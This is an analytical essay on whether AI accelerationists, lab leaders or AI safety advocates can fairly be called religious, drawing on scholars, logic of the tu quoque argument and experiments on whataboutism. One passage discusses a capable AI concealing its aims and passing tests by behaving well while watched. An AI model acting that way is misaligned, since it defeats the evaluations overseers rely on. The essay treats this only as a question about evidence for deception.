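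By this standard, Andreessen accused the wrong people. Kurzweil, who expects to merge with machines, is the clearest apocalyptic believer in the debate. Amodei promises a better world and perhaps much longer lives, but no new bodies. Doomers expect an ending with nothing after it, although those who hope a safe superintelligence would make them immortal also have an equivalent of heaven. E/acc predicts a glorious future among the stars but doesn't promise anyone now alive a place in it.

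Geraci's 2008 evidence came from popular books, so it is better evidence about the people who wrote them than about the people who now run AI labs. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies Geraci's reading to present-day promises that technology will fix the world, extend life and free the mind from the body. These promises do resemble religious ones, but medicine also promises to extend life. Geraci's explanation is weaker than his comparison. He told AP that human beings are "inherently religious", and that AI may appeal to people in Silicon Valley who have given up the usual routes to transcendence. If everyone is inherently religious, being religious doesn't distinguish AI developers from their critics.

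Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, is more cautious. In the Farsight interview *Deus in Machina*, she places talk of AI gods and demons on a spectrum from the metaphorical to the metaphysical, and says we can't prove where on it a particular interpretation falls. When Peter Thiel talks about AI and the Antichrist, for example, it isn't clear whether he means a literal Antichrist. She thinks people who speculate about the far future absorb old religious ideas without noticing, though some new groups borrow from religion on purpose to attract members.

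Singler also argues that AI easily seems godlike if you reduce God to a list of powers, such as knowing everything, because a sufficiently advanced machine could have them. She compares Levandowski's reasoning to a Turing test for divinity, in which whatever does everything a god does is a god. Religious believers find this ridiculous, which is why they end up talking about pseudo-religions and cults. Singler calls herself "methodologically agnostic" and doesn't take sides. Her work helps trace where the religious images come from, but it doesn't support either camp's charge that the other is a religion.

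Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, goes further in his book *Tech Agnostic*, arguing that technology culture keeps repeating religious patterns because people evolved them to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future. One of his main examples is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010. In it, a benevolent superintelligence would want to exist as early as possible so that it could do more good, and might torture everyone who had heard of it and failed to help build it, as an incentive. Epstein calls this "AI hell". Yudkowsky banned discussion of the thought experiment, saying that it had psychologically harmed some readers.

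The Basilisk looks like a doctrine of damnation, and *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) also describes it as implicitly religious. But Epstein calls the Basilisk a larger and more influential belief community than Levandowski's church without saying how many people believed in it, and people who were frightened by the argument had not necessarily joined a faith.

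Epstein anticipates the objection that people who talk this way are joking. He responds by citing Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who told him he considered the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity the same thing. Cannon is plainly sincere, but he was already religious and sells health supplements rather than AI, so we can't infer from his example what an atheist engineer at OpenAI believes.

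The religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns thinks critics use the comparison for the wrong purpose. In her August 2026 essay for The Immanent Frame, *Beginning the intelligence age*, she objects that Torres uses "secular religion" to accuse AI's believers of not being truly secular. She would rather use the term as "a guidepost", a sign that people are making demands in the name of a better future. Her historical example is Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" and hoped in 1904 that it would become an orthodox religious tenet. Galton wanted science to inherit religion's authority over politics and sex. Van Geuns finds a similar transfer of authority in the writing of Altman, who describes society as already a form of intelligence and says our parents and grandparents built the "scaffolding" for what comes next.

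She adds that the handover has a commercial side. AI companies train their models on what people have written and drawn, then sell access by subscription. This is her best point, and it would hold equally well if nobody involved thought in religious terms. The succession story is harder to assess, because any account of a new age, including a school textbook on the Industrial Revolution, makes the previous age look like preparation for it.

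### Five criteria and a control

A fairer comparison would choose the features of religion first, then look for them in every camp and in a control group that most people wouldn't call religious. Critics often mention five features: a superhuman being, a promised end to the present order, ritual, the authority of founders, and resistance to contrary evidence. The control group here is a peaceful national independence movement that stands in elections.

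All three AI camps expect a superhuman being in some sense. Writing as Beff Jezos, Verdon told the labs that they claimed to be building an artificial god, whereas e/acc was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reproduces the post, which is at least half a taunt. The labs expect to build a machine with superhuman abilities, and safety advocates fear that they will succeed. The independence movement has nothing comparable. This criterion therefore doesn't separate the AI camps from one another, though it does separate them from ordinary politics if the being doesn't have to be supernatural.

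E/acc, the AGI labs and safety advocates also all expect the present order to end. E/acc measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use all the energy of their planet, star or galaxy. Lab leaders write about a new age of intelligence. Safety advocates expect an ending that they want to prevent. An independence movement also wants to end the present order, though only in one country.

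The independence movement clearly has the most ritual, with its marches, anthems and anniversaries. The best examples from the labs are Sutskever's chant and effigy, and e/acc has mostly memes. Some rationalists gather for songs and speeches at the winter solstice, but there is no reason to think that Hinton or Bengio does.

Founders matter most among rationalists. Epstein describes Yudkowsky as "a kind of prophetic hero" to them. Verdon has less authority among accelerationists, since many of his supporters ignore his arguments from physics. A lab's chief executive has the ordinary power of an employer, and in 2023 Altman also had the loyalty of most of his staff. Reverence for founders isn't limited to religions, since national movements often honour theirs for generations.

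| Criterion | E/acc | AGI labs | AI safety advocates | Independence movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman being | Partly: the "thermodynamic god" is mostly rhetoric, but superhuman machines are a real hope | Yes in its powers, though engineers would build it | Yes in its powers, though they fear it | No |
| Promised end of the present order | Yes: a civilisation spread across galaxies | Yes, in the leaders' essays | Partly: they expect an end but want to prevent it | Yes, in one country |
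| Ritual | Weak: memes and slogans | Weak: a few incidents, mostly at OpenAI | Mixed: some among rationalists, little elsewhere | Yes: marches, anthems and anniversaries |
| Authority of founders | Weak: many supporters ignore the theory | Mixed: an employer's power, plus personal loyalty | Mixed: strong among rationalists, weak elsewhere | Yes: founders become national heroes |
| Resistance to contrary evidence | Strong in Verdon's estimate of the risk | Mixed: some forecasts have dates, but AGI has no fixed definition | Mixed: some forecasters revise, while others are nearly certain | Common: supporters explain away unwelcome forecasts |

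The independence movement meets four of the five criteria, at least as clearly as any of the AI camps. If a test makes it look more religious than people accused of trying to build a god, the test is too loose to show which side of the AI debate is the real religion. A different control, such as a campaign to change a parking regulation, would have scored lower because it has no founders to revere, but it also requires much less of its supporters.

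Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger popular with rationalists, made this objection before the present dispute began, in *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015). He tried to think of the least religious activities he could and found that he could still compare them to religion. In his examples, doctors are white-robed priests and the yearly check-up is a ritual. The rule against stepping in front of buses is a commandment, crosswalks are holy places, and sinners are terribly punished. By such a loose standard, anyone who hopes to improve the world or worries that it will get worse has an eschatology.

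Alexander then admits that this goes a little too far. Environmentalism seems more religious to him than gun control, because people build a whole life around it, including their friendships, art and identity. He prefers to call such groups communities or cultures, since "religion" suggests blind faith. That change of vocabulary is sensible, but if absorbing a person's life is what makes a movement religious, rationalism is more religious than e/acc. Rationalists have their own forums, parties, fiction and circles of friends, while for many people e/acc was just a label added to a Twitter name.

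Alexander also warns that members of a close community can take evidence against its central beliefs as an attack on themselves. This can happen whether or not the community believes in a god.

### What would change their minds?

How people respond to evidence matters more than their songs or founders, because it affects whether their beliefs are likely to be true. AI also offers a kind of evidence that religions usually don't, since researchers can measure which tasks an AI system completes this year that it couldn't complete last year.

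Verdon's reported estimate of the risk of catastrophe, "zero or near zero", is a problem because of how probabilities change. Bayes's rule says how far new evidence should move someone:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

Suppose a test of an AI system gives an alarming result that is 100 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should raise it to about 92%. Someone who had put it at one in a million should raise it to about one in 10,000, and might reasonably carry on as before. Someone who had put it at zero should stay there, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. So it matters a great deal whether Verdon means "zero" or "near zero". The same applies to a doomer who gives humanity no chance of surviving superintelligence, since good news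 can't change that estimate either.

Verdon gives reasons for his confidence. Truthdig quotes him saying that stories of AI doom "kind of fall apart from first principles", and reports that accelerationists expect many competing AGIs to keep a dangerous one in check. Researchers could test the second argument by putting many AI agents together and seeing whether the well-behaved ones restrain the others. But in the remarks Truthdig quotes, Verdon names no result that would raise his estimate. Measuring progress on the Kardashev scale wouldn't provide one, because energy use could rise whether or not people remained in control.

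An older strand of accelerationism makes it even harder to express doubt. Shanahan and Singler discuss the philosopher Nick Land's idea of "hyperstition", a belief that helps to make itself true, such as business confidence. If optimism helps to bring about a good future, a believer has a reason to keep bad news quiet, although confidence can't make a machine follow instructions the way it can raise a share price.

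Andreessen asked what would falsify the doomers' hypothesis, and the question applies equally to his own claim that AI can't decide to kill people because it is code and has no goals. If an AI system pursued an aim against its owner's instructions, that would look like evidence against him, but he could reply that the system was only executing code. Unless he says what behaviour would count as having a goal, no test can prove him wrong.

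The labs' leaders do make some claims that can eventually be tested. In a passage that AP quotes, Amodei imagines the defeat of most diseases over five to ten years, which is soon enough for many of his readers to check. But in his essay, that period begins only when sufficiently powerful AI arrives. *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a chapter in a book that Singler edited with Fraser Watts, argues that AI equal to human intelligence always seems to be in the future, so AI can be viewed as a millenarian project. This describes the field's long history of missed predictions well, but it is less fair to systems that already work, and a goal can stay in the future simply because it is difficult. Still, as long as the labs define AGI differently, each can decide for itself when it has arrived.

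Some safety advocates publish forecasts that other people can check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, both think advanced AI could end in disaster. They publish estimates of when AI will reach various levels of ability and revise them as new evidence comes in. Researchers can measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. If that length stopped growing, Kokotajlo and Lifland would have a clear reason to predict later dates.

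Religious forecasters also revise their dates, so doing so doesn't prove an open mind. The American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by the spring of 1844, and his followers settled on 22 October because the spring had passed. Unlike the Millerites, Kokotajlo and Lifland can change their dates beforehand, in either direction, in response to a measurement that people who disagree with them can repeat.

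They measure ability, however, not danger. A steep rise in what AI can do is consistent with both Verdon's hopes and Yudkowsky's fears. To choose between their views, we need evidence about control, such as whether more capable systems follow instructions more reliably and whether they hide what they are doing. Longtermists do say their fear would not come true if researchers learned to give AGI the right values before anyone built it, which gives a sceptic at least a rough idea of what good news would look like.

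A doomer who expects a clever AI to conceal its aims can read good behaviour as concealment. This can be rational, since a competent liar would behave well during a test. But someone who treats both good and bad behaviour as proof of danger has stopped learning from the AI's behaviour. To avoid this, safety advocates have to say in advance which tests a deceptive system would probably fail, and then treat a pass as some evidence against deception.

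*The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, a paper on the effective altruists' forum, compares warnings from evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. It argues that implicit religious narratives may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overrate the danger of AI relative to climate change. The paper is right to compare credibility, since all three groups can describe a terrible future but have very different reasons for expecting it. The climate warnings are better tested, because scientists can check their models against decades of recorded temperatures. AI forecasters have a growing record of what machines can do, but no comparable record of whether a superintelligence would escape control. On that question, Yudkowsky's near-certainty and Verdon's "near zero" both go well beyond what anyone has measured.

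## If the comparison is accurate, what does it prove?

Even if e/acc's supporters and the labs' leaders held a faith by every definition scholars have proposed, superintelligence might be harmless or might kill everyone, because we can't tell what a machine will do from the fervour of the people building it. The counter-charge could still prove something more modest, such as that Andreessen applies his standard unfairly or that a lab's assurances deserve less weight.

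### When "you too" is a fair reply

Philosophers usually list *tu quoque* among the fallacies, as a kind of *ad hominem*, an argument aimed at a person instead of at what the person said. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, thinks this is too quick. One of his examples is a father who tells his son not to smoke because it is unhealthy and addictive. The son replies that his father smokes too. If the son concluded that smoking must be fine, he would be committing the textbook fallacy, since his father's habit doesn't make tobacco any safer. But he only says that his father has no right to lecture him, and that is a claim about authority. Aikin reconstructs it roughly like this:

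1. The father recommends something and gives a reason.
2. He regularly does the opposite.
3. What people do is better evidence of what they believe than what they say, so he is probably insincere.
4. Nobody has authority on a question if they are insincere about it.
5. His word alone is therefore a poor reason to take the advice.

Aikin is writing about people whose conduct contradicts their advice, but much of this also applies to people who fail a test they set for others, as Andreessen does when he promises a utopia of his own. His inconsistency is a reason not to accept, on his word alone, that millenarian beliefs disqualify the doomers. Hitchcock (2017) similarly treats a *tu quoque* as a legitimate challenge to a critic to explain an apparent inconsistency, which the critic can sometimes do.

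Several popular versions of the counter-charge fail the conditions that Aikin adds. One condition is that the two cases must be alike. A child who must go to bed at 7:30 may complain that his father stays up later, but adults need less sleep, so there is no double standard. Andreessen could reply that he bases his optimism on two centuries of rising living standards, whereas nobody has yet seen a superintelligence do anything. The two sides would then at least be arguing about evidence, since the doomers would answer that two centuries of experience with machines that people controlled may be a poor guide to one that they don't.

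The behaviour also has to be a habit. Aikin doesn't count a vegetarian as a hypocrite for giving in once at the world's greatest barbecue. Sutskever's effigy was one evening at one retreat, so it can't establish much about how the labs normally think. Finally, the inconsistency has to be recent and involve the person's own adult choices. Someone who served as an altar boy thirty years ago can sincerely be an atheist now. Critics who quote what Yudkowsky wrote about the Singularity as a teenager are relying on the same kind of evidence.

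Even a successful attack on someone's authority may be beside the point if that person has also given an argument. Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals is right or wrong regardless of who makes it. Aikin allows one exception. A speaker who is insincere or incompetent on a subject has probably chosen the evidence selectively, so a listener who can't check the argument has some reason to distrust it too. He calls this "meta evidence". Woods (2008), in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, is also lenient toward such attacks, as long as doubt about the other side's good faith remains provisional.

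According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton thought that personal attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when someone's character bears on the point under discussion. *Poisoning the Well* (Walton, 2006) describes a kind he judged more harshly, an attack meant to stop an opponent from arguing at all on a question both sides had agreed to discuss. Sankar's advice to discount the warnings because of the ideology behind them comes close to this, since it would apply equally to the next warning, regardless of its content. A safety advocate who dismisses everything an accelerationist says as the creed of a techno-religion is doing the same.

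### Causes and reasons

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists believe in the ring because of experiments, so its origin in a dream is no reason to reject it.

In the 1940s C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, described a related habit that he called Bulverism, after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In an essay quoted by Futility Closet (2023), he says you must "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why", and complains that the modern method is to assume the error and then explain how the man became so silly. His example is a man who has done his accounts and thinks he has plenty of money in the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, you have to check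 the sum yourself. Once you have found a mistake, you can reasonably ask whether the man's hopes made him careless.

Lewis didn't deny that beliefs have causes. In a passage quoted in the comments on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he says that a reason is a special kind of cause. The Bulverist's trick is to claim that he has reasons while his opponents have only ordinary causes.

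The "God-shaped hole" is Bulverism when someone offers it in place of an argument about AI. Miller and Sankar may be right about some individuals' psychology, but a person can long for God and still be right about what a computer will do in ten years. Andreessen follows Lewis's order, at least formally, since he argues that AI can't want to kill anyone before turning to the doomers' motives. But if his argument about AI's goals fails, he has explained the doomers' error without showing that they made one.

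The psychological explanation, that AI's builders are making a god because they miss one, may also have cause and effect backwards. Balwit rejects it in The Free Press, saying that their work is so close to old questions about what we are and what comes after us that they can't do it for long without facing them. If she is right, the religious talk results from the job and can't explain why anyone took the job or thinks AGI is possible. She works for a lab, so she has an interest in this account, but it is at least as plausible as the psychological one.

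A better argument from resemblance relies on track records. Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, compares the claim that a superintelligence will soon transform the world with religious claims of a coming apocalypse, and thinks it is about as likely to be wrong. The argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it isn't Bulverism. People have often announced the end of the world and have always been mistaken, so a new announcement that sounds like the old ones deserves a low starting probability.

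How low depends on which earlier claims belong in the comparison. Someone could instead compare forecasts of superintelligence with earlier forecasts about technology, some of which came true, including physicists' warnings before 1945 that an atomic bomb was possible. The record of failed apocalypses is also slightly biased, since nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Still, Briggs's point is a reasonable place to start, and it applies equally to accelerationists who promise paradise.

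### An example with invented figures

Probability makes it easier to see how much either charge should move a listener. All the figures here are invented.

A listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the case for AI risk is sound. Then she hears that the people who make it behave like a religious movement. She thinks a movement would have a 60% chance of showing such traits if its case were sound and an 80% chance if it were unsound, because people with bad arguments rely more on fervour.

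Among 1,000 movements like this one, 200 would have a sound case, and 120 of those (60%) would show religious traits. Of the 800 with an unsound case, 640 (80%) would show them. So 120 of the 760 movements with religious traits would have a sound case. On these figures, the cult charge is weak evidence, and should lower the listener's estimate that the case is sound from 20% to about 16%.

Next she hears the counter-charge, looks into it, and decides that every movement around AI has an 80% chance of showing religious traits, whether or not its case is sound. By that estimate, 160 of the 200 sound movements and 640 of the 800 unsound ones have the traits. So 160 of the 800 movements with the traits are sound, which is 20% again. The traits don't help her tell good arguments from bad ones, so she should undo the change she made when she first heard about them.

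| What the listener thinks about religious traits | Chance of the traits if the case is sound | Chance of the traits if it is unsound | Her estimate that the case is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hasn't heard about them | | | 20% |
| They are a sign of a bad argument | 60% | 80% | 16% |
| Every movement around AI tends to have them | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Real danger makes people fervent | 80% | 60% | 25% |

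The counter-charge can cancel the cult charge, but it can't raise her estimate above where it began. To get to 25%, as in the last row, she would have to think religious traits are more common among people who are right. That is possible, since people who have noticed a real catastrophe coming might well band together and preach about it. But accusing the accelerationists of having a religion doesn't support that claim.

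The case is more complicated if the listener's 20% already includes some trust in Andreessen. Perhaps she began at 30% and came down because a man who had spent his life in software told her there was nothing to fear. If the counter-charge persuades her that he can't be trusted on this subject, she should move back towards 30%. She would be withdrawing the weight she gave his assurance, which is different from treating it as evidence of danger.

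If she instead rejects the third row and still believes that religious traits are a sign of a bad argument, she should consider both the accelerationists' paradise and the doomers' catastrophe less likely. She would then naturally give more probability to a duller outcome, in which AI is an important technology with manageable problems. A safety advocate who makes the counter-charge in this form is helping Farrell, who wants people to ignore both sects.

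### Trusting the people who decide

Lewis's advice to do the sum yourself assumes that you can see the accounts, and people outside the labs often can't. A lab's leaders know how its unreleased systems behaved in testing and choose whether to continue, and everyone else has to live with the result. The public therefore relies on the leaders' judgement as well as their arguments. Hitchcock says that evidence of self-interest or dogmatic bias raises legitimate suspicion about what someone says, and such evidence seems to matter a great deal here.

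The belief that deserves the most suspicion is that AGI must come, whoever builds it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a leader thinks his own lab's AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's would have a 15% chance. If he stops, there is some probability that the rival builds it anyway. Leaving aside the benefits of AI, stopping is safer when

chance the rival builds it × 15% < 10%

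and so when the rival's chance of building it is below two-thirds. A leader who is certain that AGI must come puts that chance at 100%, so he continues. He would also continue if he thought the risks were 40% for his lab and 45% for the rival. Once he is certain, the size of the danger no longer affects his decision, only whether his lab is a little safer than the next one.

The same certainty can come from economics, as it mostly does when Amodei explains why one company's restraint would achieve little. But its source matters if circumstances change. If the big powers agree on an enforceable ban, someone who inferred it from chip supplies and competition should become less certain, while someone who holds it as a doctrine may not, and will be making the same decision on behalf of people who never shared the doctrine. Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, makes a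 broader point in the center's *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"*, saying that Silicon Valley's doctrine that technology is simply good ends up dictating where technology takes the world.

The labs' heads also face an ordinary charge of hypocrisy, because they signed a statement about extinction and then kept building. They could use a defence that Aikin calls "tu quoque judo". His example is Al Gore, who campaigns against carbon emissions but travels by aeroplane. If even Gore, with his money and motivation, can't avoid flying, that is evidence of how badly everyone needs alternatives. Aikin compares him to a passenger in a train robbery who thinks everybody should rush the robber, and argues that the passenger isn't a hypocrite for declining to do it alone.

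Amodei could say the same about stopping. If one lab can't safely leave the race, that strengthens the case for rules that bind all of them. This is a fair defence for a leader who actually works for such rules, but it is weaker than Gore's because the race can make lab leaders very rich, while a passenger makes no such profit.

Yudkowsky has remarked that you don't have to be religious to want to build an obedient god. A machine that could cure diseases, earn trillions of dollars, defeat an enemy's army and do as it was told would appeal to an atheist, a shareholder or a dictator. Greed, ambition and kindness would all lead to the same project, so explaining the lab leaders' motives as religious adds little. The remark doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's own objection to the project, because he thinks the machine won't obey.

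The remark doesn't refute the case for distrust, however, because a leader blinded by ambition is no safer than one blinded by faith. The public needs a way to check the leaders' claims, for example by having outsiders test a system before the lab releases it. The argument also applies to safety advocates whenever they ask a government to act on their judgement. A ban would harm other people too, including any patients whom a delayed technology would have saved, so legislators should also ask Yudkowsky for evidence.

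### Yudkowsky's essays on cults

Yudkowsky was answering the cult charge long before Andreessen made it. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with a report that Wikipedia's top administrators had a secret mailing list and had become obsessed with banning critics. One reportedly decided that a user was a spy because the user was so productive. Yudkowsky attributes this behaviour to ordinary human nature, not to anything sinister about wanting to organise the world's knowledge. People divide the world into insiders and outsiders, and they praise whatever they love too much. Yudkowsky argues that a good cause doesn't protect its followers from these tendencies, so they have to keep working against them.

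He therefore thinks people should ask "How much cultishness and where?" rather than "Is it a cult?" Even science has some, he says, if journals prefer papers by famous authors. If he is right that every cause drifts toward cultishness, whether it is "good, bad, or silly", then the third row of the table is about right, and religious traits are very weak evidence about who is correct.

*Cultish Countercultishness*, which he published later the same month, is about people who nervously ask whether a group is a cult. He points out that many of the usual warning signs also describe political parties and companies, so accusers and defenders can both claim victory by choosing which signs to cite. He advises anyone interested in a claim to "look at the idea, not the people", because cultishness is a property of groups more than of hypotheses. Some behaviour, such as depriving members of sleep or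 threatening to beat dissenters, is reason enough not to join a group, whatever the group is called. He suspects that people who ask the question nervously are usually afraid of holding beliefs their friends would find odd.

The essays are convenient for Yudkowsky, and he half admits it, observing that a real evil guru would also write a persuasive explanation of why his group wasn't a cult. In *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?* he says he can't look into his readers' minds to see whether they agree with him because he makes sense or because he has "developed creepy mind-control powers". He also said his own subject was at risk, since people might come to imagine a powerful AI as an agent that agrees with every nice thing anyone says about it. Critics now say something close to this about the labs.

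His theory of drift is open to doubt. A reader of the first essay objected that calling cultishness a high-entropy state implies that there are more possible cultish groups than sane ones, and asked whether that was true. Another suggested that a group devoted to rationality might be more honest because critics could hold it to its own standard, and a third replied that the group could redefine rationality. A commenter on *EA may look like a cult and it's not just optics* doubts that organisations with a few cultish features tend to acquire more. The commenter also argues that a bad practice is bad for specific reasons, not because cults do it too, so criticising it directly is more useful than hinting at cults.

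Critics can point to specific problems in the rationalists' later history. People interviewed for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* said that the Sequences, Yudkowsky's collected essays, create the raw material for a cult. The article doesn't accuse him of running one, and says he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. But it also says many of the readers he attracts are looking for an authority they can trust. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to move into a rationalist group house, while people deciding whether to regulate AI have reason to check the rationalists' arguments instead of relying on their reputation for clear thinking.

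## Did the counter-charge persuade anyone?

No published experiment or poll appears to have tested the counter-charge, so nobody can say with confidence that it has persuaded anyone. But researchers have tested similar replies in other disputes. Religious conservatives, who seem most likely to accept the argument, have also said a lot publicly about AI.

### Persuading whom, and of what

A listener could respond to the counter-charge by dropping the cult charge against AI safety advocates, by trusting the labs less, or by deciding that AI is dangerous and that governments should restrict it. Safety advocates mainly want the third response, but it is the least likely because the counter-charge provides no evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

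The men who made the cult charge haven't withdrawn it, and both Andreessen and Sankar repeated it in 2026. Sankar started talking about a "God-shaped hole" after Miller berated him, but Christians have used the phrase for generations, so he may not have got it from Miller. If he did, he adopted the insult but not Miller's conclusion that work on superhuman AI should stop.

Undecided officials matter more because they write the rules, but they seldom say which argument persuaded them. A senator who accuses Silicon Valley of building a false god may have believed it for years, or may be saying it because voters approve. Among safety advocates, the argument can raise morale, which helps a campaign but isn't persuasion. Some of them also resisted it, and Miller had to defend his speech to sceptical readers of LessWrong.

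### Governments that answer "you too"

The closest experiments concern foreign policy, where people call a *tu quoque* "whataboutism". In August and September 2021, two political scientists tested how well it works on 2,452 American adults.

Each participant read two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government had secretly given $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, it was holding refugees in crowded, violent detention centres and planned to deport them. The researchers picked the government at random from Russia, Turkey and Germany. In every version, the United States condemned the government's actions and promised to punish it.

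The participants then read the government's response, which the researchers also picked at random. The government either made no comment, denied the accusation, or accused the United States of double standards. In the last case, it cited a recent American misdeed of the same kind, a similar one from decades earlier, or the unrelated torture of suspected terrorists.

Whataboutism worked well. When the foreign government pointed to similar American misdeeds, approval of the American criticism was 18 percentage points lower than when it made no comment, and support for economic sanctions was 10 points lower. When it pointed to similar misdeeds from the 1930s to the 1950s, the drops were 13 and 9 points. Bringing up torture lowered approval by 7 points and had no clear effect on support for sanctions.

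The researchers had expected Americans to listen more to a friendly country, but found almost no difference. Approval fell by 21 points when the reply came from Russia and by 22 when it came from Germany. In a second experiment, with 3,200 people in January 2022, they tested ways the United States could respond. It didn't help for the United States to dismiss the reply as a distraction. In the refugee story, admitting fault and describing reforms won back 11 points of approval, and citing America's wider record of helping refugees won back 8. None of the responses won back approval in the election story.

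This seems encouraging at first for anyone Andreessen has called a cultist. As the accuser, he is in the position of the United States, so a reply that quotes his own promise of utopia should make people less willing to go along with his accusation. The reply should work best if the promise is recent and closely resembles what he accuses others of, and it may not matter much whether the audience likes the person replying.

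But the participants were judging whether the United States should criticise and punish another country, not whether secret payments to French candidates do any harm. The equivalent result for AI would be that fewer people hold the cult charge against safety advocates. That would help the advocates defend themselves, but it wouldn't mean that more people fear superintelligence.

The stories also cited independent fact-checkers who had confirmed the American misdeeds. A fact-checker can confirm what Andreessen wrote, but not that accelerationism is a religion. The participants were also Americans hearing about their own government, which many of them had presumably trusted. The researchers estimated that nearly a third of the lost approval came from participants doubting that the American criticism was sincere. An official who already expects a venture capitalist to defend his investments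 has less trust in him to lose, so the counter-charge would probably have a smaller effect.

The experiments also give safety advocates reason for caution. Tegmark and Miller accused first, as America did, and a lab's defenders can reply by quoting what Yudkowsky wrote about the Singularity in 2000. Safety advocates would probably do best to admit the resemblance and explain what has changed since then, although admitting fault helped in only one of the two stories.

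### How fair the reply sounds

*The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998) reports an older experiment on everyday arguments. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam gave 92 Dutch secondary-school pupils, most of them 16 or 17, a set of 48 short dialogues. In each one, a speaker gives an opinion and a reason for it, and a second speaker replies. The pupils rated how reasonable the reply was, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable).

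The reply was a sound argument in 12 of the dialogues and a personal attack of some kind in the other 36. For example, one speaker advises a partner to eat less chocolate, and the partner answers that the speaker's own tummy is getting bigger. The table gives the average ratings, with an invented equivalent from the AI dispute for each kind of reply.

| Kind of reply | Average rating | An equivalent in the AI dispute |
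|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 5.29 | "Here is why a program can pursue a goal that its owner didn't choose." |
| "You too" | 4.45 | "You promise a utopia yourself." |
| Hidden motive | 3.9 | "You only say that because you invest in AI." |
| Direct insult | 2.91 | "You're a deranged cultist, so what would you know?" |

The pupils found "you too" arguments slightly more reasonable than unreasonable, and much more reasonable than insults. The counter-charge can take either form. Pointing out that Andreessen fails his own test is a "you too" argument, while saying "the accelerationists are the real cult" is close to an insult, and people may hear only the insult.

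The setting also mattered. The researchers set the dialogues in family life, politics or science. The pupils rejected direct insults in all three, but they judged "you too" and accusations of a hidden motive unreasonable only when scientists were arguing. The AI dispute is both political and scientific, so a reply that seems fair to a political audience may annoy people who want to know whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

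Some of the replies the researchers classed as sound were also personal. In one, a speaker insists that his research has always been honest, and the other person replies that the speaker has twice been caught tampering with his results. The reply is fair because the speaker's honesty is the subject.

The pupils were teenagers in one country in the 1990s, and the researchers had told them to assume that both speakers were telling the truth. Every dialogue ended with a reply, so the ratings can't show whether "you too" does better than no reply. The researchers also asked the pupils only whether a reply was reasonable, not whether it had changed their minds about chocolate.

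Summarizing the larger project that followed, Garssen writes in *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks* that people consistently judge personal attacks unreasonable in clear cases, especially when the attack is plain abuse. Real disputes are rarely that clear, because a good polemicist mixes the insult with some evidence.

### Joe Allen and the populist right

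Some of the conservatives whom Miller hoped to recruit had reached much the same view before he spoke.

Joe Allen, one of the best known, contributes to *War Room*, the programme hosted by Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In 2023 he published *Dark Aeon*, subtitled *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Allen treats transhumanism as a rival faith that turns people's devotion from their creator to a machine. He was making nearly the full counter-charge two years before Miller's speech.

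*The MAGA Case Against AI Accelerationism* (Wright, 2025) is a conversation with Allen about where the populist right stands, from August 2025, a few weeks before that speech. Wright and Allen discussed whether most of Trump's coalition is accelerationist, how the pandemic set off a backlash within it against technology companies, and why Palantir has enemies in both parties. They also discussed the conservative case for regulating AI and whether fear of China, the usual objection to slowing down, should outweigh fear of AI.

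Much of this has little to do with AI safety advocates. Someone who came to distrust technology companies during the pandemic, or who worries about Klaus Schwab, the World Economic Forum founder whom the two men also discussed, didn't need Yudkowsky to make him suspicious. But they also discussed Allen's "p(doom)", the rationalists' slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. So Allen has taken at least some of his vocabulary from safety advocates. He seems to have borrowed their way of talking about risk but concluded independently that transhumanism is a false religion.

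Allen is also an unusual representative of religious conservatives, since part of the conversation is about his being a "Christ-loving pagan". His example shows that the counter-charge can be compatible with support for regulation, but it doesn't show how many churchgoers agree with him.

### The Vatican on idols and Babel

On 28 January 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a long note on AI and human intelligence. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, they mention that some scientists and futurists hope AGI will bring unimaginable advances. They then say that as society loses its connection with the transcendent, some people are tempted to look to AI for meaning or fulfilment, and that people can truly find these only with God.

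This is the same idea as the God-shaped hole, though the note doesn't use that phrase, and it appeared seven months before Miller's speech. The note then states that "the presumption of substituting God for an artifact of human making is idolatry". To support this, it cites the commandment against graven images and the story of the golden calf, both from Exodus. The Vatican departments add that AI may be more seductive than the old idols because, unlike a statue, it can talk.

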